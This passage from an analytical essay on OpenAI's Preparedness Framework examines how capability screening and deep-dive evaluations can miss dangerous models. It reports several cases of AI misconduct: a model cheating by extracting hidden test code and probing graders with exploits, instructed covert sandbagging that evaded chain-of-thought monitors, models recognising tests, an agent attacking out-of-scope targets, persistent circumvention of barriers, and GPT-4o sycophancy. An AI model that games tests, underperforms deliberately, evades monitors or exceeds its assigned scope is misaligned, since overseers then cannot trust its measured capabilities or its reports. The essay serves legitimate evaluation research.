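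The errors don't necessarily cancel out. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required, or the tests may have accepted incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

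Red-teaming the model would probably not reveal such faults, because they are in the questions. But auditing the questions fits the purpose OpenAI gave deep dives in its April 2025 announcement, to check the tests. ProtocolQA, on which Astra scored barely higher than o3, would be a good candidate.

A saturated test has a different weakness. Once almost every new model scores above the indicative threshold, the test can flag that a model may have reached a capability level but can no longer help rule that out. The two biology tests that OpenAI may retire have this problem. A saturated test may also fail to show how far a model exceeds the level it was built to measure, so OpenAI could miss a model crossing the Critical threshold. METR, the nonprofit that tested o3, has this difficulty with long tasks. In January, it expanded its suite of software tasks to 228, but only 31 of them would take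 a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). That leaves few tasks for comparing models that can already do a day's work.

### Cheating

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 failed mainly because the model cheated. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports detecting more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its interim submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

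The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A figure of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

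Each of the three rules for scoring cheating can mislead. If METR counts cheating as failure, Sol gets no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, so the evaluation could miss a threshold crossing. If METR counts it as success, Sol gets credit for work it didn't do, which could cause a false alarm. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the resulting figures robust.

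METR still concluded that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was probably right, since Critical requires fully or almost fully automated AI research. But a trend is weakest as evidence when a model has jumped ahead of it, which is also when failing to notice that the model has crossed the threshold would do the most harm.

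Cheating is harder to dismiss in cybersecurity because a model that breaks into the hidden parts of its test environment has shown some of the hacking ability the test is meant to measure. A grader that only marks the attempt as a failure discards that evidence.

This assessment by outside experts gives some idea of what a deep dive can do about cheating. METR detected the cheating and kept a misleading number from being taken at face value, but it could not determine the right number. To do that, it would have needed new tasks without the loopholes, or people to supervise long attempts, as OpenAI's security experts did for Astra.

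### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model several questions about which kind each transcript was. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1.

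The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they recognise one unprompted or act on it.

Apollo Research read GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to look for unprompted awareness of being tested. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at high effort. Apollo Research had three days to test for deception and sabotage, and it believes that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator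 declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for a similar reason.

How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is still uncertain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that stated they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high rate of stated awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a reassuring result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. A low rate offers little reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

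A model that recognises it is in a capability test might hold back, so that the test misses that it has crossed a threshold, or look for a way to cheat, which could produce a false alarm. In a test of behaviour, a model may also act carelessly because it thinks nothing is real, and so look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment in simulated hacking challenges, but Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet say how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

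Deep dives have this problem too, since a red-teamer's scenario can also look like a test. More realistic tests may help. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, far less than in Apollo Research's scenarios, although the two sets of tasks were very different. This works for coding because OpenAI has plenty of real examples, but it would be harder for biological weapons.

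Another remedy is to adjust the model's internal activity so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues did this successfully with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. OpenAI could try this on its own models, but an outside assessor would need access to their internals.

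### Deliberate underperformance

For capability thresholds, the most worrying use of test awareness is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI studied it by telling Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on two sets of tasks and checking whether other AI models, acting as monitors, noticed.

One set was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, on which the instruction lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A fall of that size could change a finding, since it would have taken Astra's uncorrected score on TroubleshootingBench from about 48% to about 33%, below the indicative threshold of 36.4%.

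OpenAI then told the models to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the WMDP questions that Astra got wrong on purpose, but nearly all of Sol's. On the other set, software engineering tasks, it caught none of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system, which covers the model's actions as well as its reasoning, did no better on WMDP and missed almost everything from both models. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

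One reason may be that Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned, however, that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question needs no reasoning, so a monitor may have nothing suspicious to read.

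OpenAI asked Astra to underperform in all these experiments, so they provide little evidence about whether it would ever do so unprompted. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was watching but didn't instruct it to evade the monitor, Astra made no visible attempt to hide its sandbagging on WMDP.

Sandbagging can make tests miss that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can hardly cause a false alarm, since a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. Whether a deep dive would catch it depends on the method. An expert who talks to the model at length may notice that it explains a procedure well but fails easy questions about it. Testers could also train the model briefly on correct answers to part of the test. If its score on the rest rose far more than such training could explain, it had probably been holding back. A study with novices would be a weaker check, because a model that deliberately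 gave them slightly worse advice would look like one that couldn't help much.

### Better tools, longer runs and more agents

Even if OpenAI avoids all these problems, the best score anyone could get (*A* in the earlier notation) can keep rising after a model's release while the measured score (*S*) stays the same. Later improvements therefore tend to cause missed crossings.

There are few public measurements of such gains for dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI's own tests contain a few clues. The helpful-only o3 beat the median expert on ProtocolQA only when it could browse the web. Astra's attack on a browser took 29 hours, so it would have counted as a failure in a test with a 24-hour limit. Both results depended on testers' choices about tools or time limits.

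Li and colleagues measured the effect of better prompts on how well models recognise tests, but not on dangerous capabilities. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions, chosen mainly for their performance with GPT-4.1. When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model, AUROC rose by up to 0.08. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing because the old questions already suited it. Testers who use the same prompts for every model to keep results comparable may therefore underestimate some models, and they can't know in advance which ones.

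Instructions can have a larger effect on what models do. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the wording was changed slightly to rule out internet access more explicitly, the same model did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). This result is about behaviour, not ability, but it shows that a rate measured with one set of instructions may reveal little about the rate with another.

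Running many copies of a model can turn a rare success into a likely one. Suppose that a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. If 64 copies each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73

A test with one attempt per task would probably record a failure, but someone with enough computing power to run many attempts would usually succeed. In practice, the gain from repeated attempts is often smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The gain also depends on being able to tell which attempt worked. This is easy with a break-in, but a novice in a laboratory can't try 64 suggested procedures at once.

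Copies that communicate may also do things that none of them would do alone. OpenAI is only beginning to test for this. It showed models a simulated message board with instructions to behave improperly, such as by revealing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and took improper actions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and took no improper actions. OpenAI also noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user communicated with one another, but acknowledges that no test in Astra's card measures this.

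A deep dive before release can reduce the problem if skilled people use the best tools available, because they will find some of the gains before the public does. They can't try a tool that doesn't exist yet, so OpenAI has to repeat the deep dive when a much better tool appears.

### Failures that first appeared in use

Longer runs can also bring out behaviour that shorter tests never reach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an unreleased model that can work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI gave its staff limited access and monitored the model, which took unwanted actions that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

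Earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to a result that nobody would have approved. A test would miss this behavior if it scored each action separately or ended before the model had time to become so persistent.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. Tests based on real incidents are a good way to prevent repeat failures, but they can only be built after a failure has occurred.

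The post concerns behaviour, so these failures do not count as missed crossings of a capability threshold under the framework. They still matter for capability findings, because a model that persists for days may succeed at tasks it appeared unable to do in an hour. Experts could have found the problem before staff used the model if they had let it run for as long as the staff did. Apollo Research's three days with Astra would have been too short to observe a week-long run. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers must also monitor models in use and be able to withdraw them.

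### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, despite experts' doubts about it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem did not involve a capability threshold. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update passed the company's checks.

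The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy under control. The automated tests of the finished model generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

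Some of the expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it now says was "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on 25 April, ten days after it issued version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and began to reverse it three days later.

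This was the equivalent of missing a threshold crossing, and the experts had partly caught it. They had spent time with the model, which can reveal faults that nobody has yet identified and so nobody has written a test for. A proper investigation of their unease might have found the cause. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch because of such qualitative signals, even when the numbers look good. That promise covers problems of model behaviour, while Version 2 of the framework lets the SAG decide how much weight, if any, to give an expert's doubts.

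The case also adds to the problem with version 2's circular rule for updates, because it shows that testing each change separately may not reveal their combined effect. Small updates could combine to produce a dangerous ability in the same way, although OpenAI reports no case of this.

The account describes one occasion on which expert testers' doubts were justified, but gives no figure for how often testers had similar doubts about versions that turned out to be fine. Without that figure, nobody can tell how reliably such unease predicts a problem, so the account doesn't show that OpenAI should have stopped the release whenever an expert felt uneasy.

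## How often would a two-stage design miss a dangerous model?

Nobody knows how often the two-stage design in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework would miss a dangerous model. The design closely resembles one used in medicine, where doctors give many people a cheap screening test and then give those who screen positive a slower, more reliable one. Statisticians have studied the errors of such designs for decades, and their methods can show how errors at the two stages combine and what OpenAI would have to measure to know its miss rate.

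### Screening, then confirming

Four measures describe how well a screening test works:

- Sensitivity is the share of models past the capability threshold that the test flags. OpenAI calls this recall.
- Specificity is the share of models below the threshold that the test leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that really are past the threshold. OpenAI calls this precision.
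- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged models that really are below the threshold.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose OpenAI deploys 100 models, 10 of which are past the High threshold, and the scalable evaluations have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. They flag 8 of the 10 dangerous models and, by mistake, 9 of the other 90. So 17 models go to a deep dive, and the other 83 go unflagged, including 2 that are past the threshold. The positive predictive value is 8/17, or 47%, and the negative predictive value is 81/83, or 98%.

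Now suppose that a deep dive recognises 90% of the dangerous models it examines. It confirms 7.2 of the 8 on average, so the overall sensitivity is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The two stages together miss 28% of the dangerous models, compared with 20% for the screen alone, but the deep dives remove nearly all the false alarms. The table compares this design with three alternatives, also assuming that a deep dive wrongly labels 5% of the safe models it examines as dangerous.

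| Design | Dangerous models caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Deep dives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only, and treat every flagged model as High | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Screen, then a deep dive on flagged models | 7.2 | 0.45 | 17 |
| The same, with lower indicative thresholds (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.7) | 8.55 | 1.35 | 36.5 |
| A deep dive on every model | 9 | 4.5 | 100 |

A deep dive done only after the screen flags a model can't catch dangerous models that the screen missed, and it can wrongly clear ones that the screen caught. Unless the deep dive is perfect, adding it therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses. OpenAI can restore the lost sensitivity by lowering the indicative thresholds, but in this example it would then need more than twice as many deep dives.

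The 0.72 figure applies only where a reassuring deep dive can clear a flagged model. OpenAI's precautionary designations in biology are closer to the first row, so they avoid the second source of misses.

Predictive values also depend on how common dangerous models are. If 50 of the 100 deployments were past the threshold, the same screen would flag 40 of them and miss 10. Those 10 would be among 55 unflagged models, so the negative predictive value would fall from 98% to 82%. A clean set of scores therefore becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, even if the tests work as well as before.

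### When the screen is itself a series of tests

OpenAI has screened for High in cybersecurity with three tests: the set of capture-the-flag puzzles; CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications; and Cyber Range, which requires multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that doing very well on all three is necessary but not sufficient for High. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could not rule out High.

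This rule also gives up some sensitivity to gain specificity. If each test catches 90% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, all three will flag only 73% of them (0.9³). If the tests always miss the same models, the figure stays at 90%. Flagging any model that passes at least one test would miss far fewer dangerous models, but if each test has a specificity of 90%, it could also flag up to 30% of safe models.

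OpenAI has a reasonable argument for its rule. It studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating whole attacks, and operating consistently. If an attacker needs all three, a model that lacks one is below the threshold. But the tests only estimate these skills, and a small error in one estimate can change the finding. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about 3 attempts in 102. If the CVE-Bench scores determined the finding, chance alone could have put the two models on different sides of the threshold.

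### Why flagged models can't reveal the screen's recall

In version 2, OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high recall". Suppose it gives deep dives only to the 17 flagged models in the example and, for simplicity, that the deep dives are always right. It learns that 8 of the 17 are dangerous, which is a fair estimate of precision, but it learns nothing about the other 83 models. If it calculates recall from only the models it examined, it gets 100% no matter how many dangerous models the screen missed, because the screen flagged every dangerous model OpenAI knows about.

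Medical researchers call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example. Doctors scan 500 patients for cancer, and 100 have abnormal scans. Of those, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

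Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction extends the results to the patients who had no biopsy:

- Abnormal scans: 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 cancers
- Normal scans: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cancers

The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of only 57%. Such mistakes have been common in published research. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias that the researchers had not recognised.

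The correction needs at least some confirmed results for people who screened negative, and it is unreliable when there are few misses among them. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers point out that one patient in 500 should not change a sound method's estimate so much. This is a problem for OpenAI because a good screen produces few misses, which makes its sensitivity the hardest to estimate.

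*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that the correction also assumes that only the screening result influenced who had the second test. OpenAI would break this assumption if it investigated only the unflagged models that made its staff uneasy. Misses would probably be unusually common among these models, so the screen would look worse than it is. Choosing models that were easy to clear would make the screen look better than it is.

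OpenAI might try to fill the gap by watching how unflagged models behave after release, but this is a different and weaker check. de Groot and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study of a simple test for broken elbows. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while most of those who passed only had a phone call a week or so later. But 181 of those who passed had an X-ray anyway. When the researchers used these patients to correct the results, the test's negative predictive value fell below the 97% that its users wanted. Similarly, if nobody has yet used a released model to make a weapon, that is weak evidence that it couldn't help someone make one.

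### Deep dives on models that passed

OpenAI could estimate its miss rate by giving deep dives to a random sample of unflagged models. In the example, 2 of the 83 unflagged models are dangerous. If OpenAI checks 8 of them at random, and a deep dive always recognises a dangerous model, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (75 × 74)/(83 × 82) ≈ 0.18

So OpenAI would do almost 50% more deep dives than it already does on flagged models, and it would find nothing four times out of five.

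Finding no dangerous models among the unflagged ones would not prove much either. Suppose OpenAI checks 20 unflagged models and all are safe. At 95% confidence, the share of unflagged models that are dangerous could still be as high as *q*, where (1 − *q*)²⁰ = 0.05, or about 14%. Because 20 is a large share of the 83 unflagged models, an exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit of 10 dangerous models. But if there were 10, the screen would have caught only 8 of 18 dangerous models, a sensitivity of 44%. Even after more than doubling the number of deep dives, OpenAI couldn't say whether its screen caught nearly all the dangerous models or fewer than half.

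Misses are more likely among models that scored just below an indicative threshold, so OpenAI could check a larger share of those and adjust its calculations for the uneven sampling. If 20 of the 83 unflagged models scored just below a threshold and both dangerous models were among them, checking 8 of those 20 would find at least one of the two 65% of the time. OpenAI should still check a few low scorers, because a faulty test or deliberate underperformance could put a dangerous model far below the threshold.

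A company may need years to accumulate 83 unflagged deployments worth checking, and by then both the models and the tests will have changed. A deep dive may also miss a dangerous model for the same reason the screen did. If deep dives caught only half of the dangerous models that the screen had missed, the chance of finding one with 8 random checks would fall from 18% to about 9%.

Even so, a few random checks would be worthwhile. A single confirmed miss would show that the screen can fail and give OpenAI a case to study. The checks would also discourage staff from assuming that a model with low scores will never be examined more closely.

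### Errors that related models share

The calculations so far treat each deployment as independent, but models from one company are often closely related. Later models may share training data and methods with earlier ones, and some are copies of earlier models with small changes. If a weakness in the tests makes them miss an ability in one model, they may miss the same ability in every related model.

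In an extreme case, the 100 deployments form ten families of ten, and all ten dangerous models are in one family. If the screen either catches or misses the whole family, there is an 80% chance that it misses none of the dangerous models and a 20% chance that it misses all ten. The average is still two misses, but if the misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in ten million.

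Shared errors also weaken the evidence from sampling. If OpenAI checked 20 unflagged models from only four such families and found nothing, it would have the equivalent of four independent checks, and the upper limit on the miss rate would rise from 14% to 53%. But a large cluster of misses is easier to find. If the screen missed all ten dangerous models, 8 random checks would find at least one of them 62% of the time, and that would be a reason to suspect its whole family.

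Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. These are errors in models' answers, not in a screen's findings, so we can't use them to estimate how often a screen would miss two related models together. But they suggest that a misleading question can distort many models' scores in the same direction.

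They also matter for tests that AI models grade. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, this overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, because correct answers were marked wrong whenever the key was wrong. An old grader could therefore hide a new model's progress. OpenAI was still using o1-preview to grade its long-form biology questions in November 2025, more than a year after releasing it. The detailed marking guides for those questions should make the problem much smaller than in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

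A second opinion from another company's model adds less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs. By the usual formula, three forecasters with errors that correlated are worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper puts the typical correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3, so people may offer a more independent check than another AI model would. That is a point in favour of deep dives by human experts, provided that they don't rely on the same AI tools.

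### How quickly a finding goes out of date

Even a correct finding applies only to the model OpenAI tested. Suppose some measure of capability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every four months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/4), which is about 2.8 after six months and 8 after twelve. If a deep dive found that the best model could complete four-hour tasks, a model released a year later could complete 32-hour tasks.

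At that rate, capability would grow by about 15% during the 25 days OpenAI took to assess Astra, and 2.8-fold in the six months between the end of Active Site's laboratory trial and the publication of its results. If a model has a quarter of the ability that a threshold requires, its successors should reach the threshold in about eight months, so a deep dive that finds a wide safety margin can stay useful for longer than one that finds a narrow margin. These estimates hold only for abilities that grow steadily. Being able to do tasks eight times as long doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous, and nobody has shown that the ability to help with biological weapons follows the same curve.

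The scores of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag puzzles have grown unevenly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. But the security company XBOW (2025) notes that GPT-5 had done slightly worse in OpenAI's tests than o3, released four months earlier. And in February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on the puzzles. Deep dives scheduled at regular intervals based on average growth would have been too frequent for most of this period and too infrequent in the autumn of 2025.

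The two scores also come from different models. GPT-5 was a general-purpose model, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was built for programming and was the first model OpenAI had trained to keep working after its context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) fills up. OpenAI calls this ability compaction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the model's improved ability to handle long tasks as a main cause of the higher cyber scores. The rise is therefore partly due to a change in the kind of model and in how OpenAI ran it, and isn't the growth rate of a single system. Neither score is comparable with the 59% that o3 achieved in April, because OpenAI replaced many of the puzzles in July.

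More frequent expert assessments might not have detected this rise. Irregular, called Pattern Labs when it tested o3, assessed both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although OpenAI rated neither High in cybersecurity. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes the GPT-5 assessment. GPT-5 solved 29 of Irregular's 41 challenges and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26, so the newer model appeared slightly weaker. OpenAI explains that Irregular did not make full use of compaction in the time it had.

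The automated results were probably closer to the truth. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also passed four simulated network attacks that GPT-5 had failed, so the improvement was not limited to puzzles. In this case, the slow expert stage seems to have been less sensitive than the screen it was meant to check. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judged the model to be below High, but recommended making the cyber tests harder and continuing to pay attention to whether outside testers were drawing out its full ability.

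If the scalable evaluations miss a danger at one release, they may still catch it later, because OpenAI runs them again on the next frontier model. If each test had an independent 20% chance of missing the danger, three tests would all miss it less than 1% of the time. That estimate is far too optimistic because the tests share errors, so when one misses a danger, the next is more likely to miss it too. But more capable models should also be easier to catch, if the tests are hard enough.

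*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a simple mathematical model of this. It ranks tests by the level of danger each can detect. If an AI model is a distance *d* past the threshold, and tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per unit of distance, the chance that no test has yet detected the crossing is *e*^(−*kd*). The chance of a miss therefore shrinks as AI models advance, but only where there are tests beyond the threshold.

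Bova and colleagues also use illustrative numbers. On a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, weak but evenly spread testing has just under a 10% chance of never detecting the crossing. When testing does detect the crossing, the average delay is 1.5 units of progress, or six months if each unit were one doubling. If tests are scarce above level 6, the chance of never detecting the crossing rises to 40%. Making the detection rate four times higher up to level 6 lowers that chance to about 10%. OpenAI therefore needs sensitive tests just above each threshold and harder tests beyond it. Otherwise, a model that crosses the threshold undetected may stay undetected as it improves.

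OpenAI has partly allowed for how quickly its models are improving. Three weeks after it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex as High 79 days after the system card that placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below that level.

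## What should trigger a deep dive?

In the introduction to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises "periodic deeper dives that validate those scalable evaluations", but it never says how often they will happen. It does commit to reviewing the framework itself at least once a year.

The later passages leave the decision to OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can ask for a deep dive when it needs more evidence, and OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only "when available and feasible". Even if automated scores indicate that a model "may possess or may be nearing" a Critical capability, the SAG "retains discretion" over when to request a deep dive. This discretion is surprising because the passage concerns the most dangerous models and describes a clear warning sign.

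### Checking the tests and settling a doubtful model

Deep dives serve to check the tests and, when a model's scores leave doubt, to settle whether it has crossed a capability threshold.

A deep dive can check a scalable evaluation or settle doubts about a particular model. An evaluation needs checking when models have learned its answers, when new research casts doubt on it as a proxy, or when it is old. Doubts about a model need to be settled before its release.

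Version 2 has a procedure only for cases where a model's capabilities are in doubt. The SAG reads the Capabilities Report and can ask for more evidence. It can also consider how sound the tests are, but only when deciding about a particular model. Verification bias arises when a faulty test gives low scores, because the report then looks reassuring and the SAG has little reason to request the study that would expose the fault.

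The procedure also starts late. The SAG receives the Capabilities Report after the automated tests, when the release may be close, but a laboratory study can take months. By then, the SAG can recommend that OpenAI hold the model back, treat it as High as a precaution, or go ahead without the study. The AI Lab Watch commentary on version 2 suggests that OpenAI could add a safety buffer to its scores, a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would gain, so that it wouldn't have to fit all its testing into the period before a release. A trigger that works months ahead, such as a forecast, would also help.

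### Ten possible triggers

OpenAI could replace some of this discretion with triggers, which are signs that require a deep dive whenever they appear. The table lists ten candidate triggers.

| Trigger | Observable sign | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Score near its mark | The top of the 95% confidence interval reaches the indicative threshold | The model |
| Tests that disagree | The model beats the mark on one test and falls well short on a related one | Both |
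| Saturated or contaminated test | Several models in a row beat the mark, or a model does much better on old questions than on new ones | The test |
| Jump beyond forecast | A score is above the range that OpenAI wrote down before testing | The model |
| New elicitation method | A new prompt, scaffold or training method raises the score of a model that OpenAI has already tested | The model |
| New tools, fine-tuning or released weights | OpenAI plans to launch the change | The model |
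| Signs of underperformance | The model fails easy questions but answers hard ones, or a little training raises its score sharply | Both |
| Incident in use or testing | The model does something that its scores suggested it couldn't do | Both |
| Elapsed time | A date arrives | The test |
| Random selection | A release comes up in a draw | Both |

### Triggers based on scores

A deep dive is most likely to change a finding when a score is close to its indicative threshold. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls it "super unwise" to rely only on automated tests near the borderline, and wants OpenAI to be very generous with deep dives whenever there is any doubt. OpenAI could run a deep dive whenever the top of a score's confidence interval reaches the threshold. On a 100-question test with a 60% threshold, this would cover scores of 51% or more. The strongest version of o3 would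 probably have qualified under this rule on ProtocolQA.

This trigger does nothing about a score that is low because the test is wrong. It can also demand more deep dives than OpenAI could run. Suppose that a model takes four independent tests, and that each score has a 10% chance of falling just below its mark. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

Astra's biology test results conflicted. After the correction for refusals, it beat three of its four marks for High but fell well short on ProtocolQA. Either a test was misleading or the tests measured different abilities, and experts might be able to find out which. But some conflict is normal, because OpenAI wants its tests to cover different skills. Consistent results can also be misleading if the tests share a flaw. A company could also remove a conflict by dropping the test that produced the conflicting result.

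When a test is saturated or contaminated, it's better to audit or replace the test once than to start a new study of each model. Every strong model beats a saturated test, so every release would otherwise need its own study. OpenAI revised the test in this way with ExploitBench, when it collected browser flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Contamination is easy to overlook, since a model that has memorised an answer may give no sign of it.

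An unexpected jump is worrying because nobody yet knows what caused it or how far it extends. To use this trigger, OpenAI would write down the range it expects for each score before testing. If it had expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to roughly match GPT-5's 27% on capture-the-flag puzzles, the actual score of 76% would have triggered a deep dive. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI uses forecasts to decide whether to test a model during development, but it does not commit to forecasting scores.

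The trigger depends on honest forecasts, because a team that always predicts a very wide range will never see a surprise. A model that improves steadily can also reach a capability threshold without a surprising score. Even good forecasts will cause false alarms. If OpenAI forecasts 90% ranges for 12 independent tests, each score has a 5% chance of landing above its range, so there is a 46% chance that at least one will.

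OpenAI could look for jumps in a general measure of ability instead. Perplexity, which it has proposed as a common measure for the industry, takes little compute and doesn't depend on any one set of exam questions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The published values also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

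A trigger based on perplexity alone would miss the gains from reasoning, which is where a trigger is most needed under version 2. Those gains are why OpenAI expected more frequent releases and built the scalable evaluations. The comparison between laboratories matters little for a trigger used inside one company.

### Triggers based on changes to a model or its use

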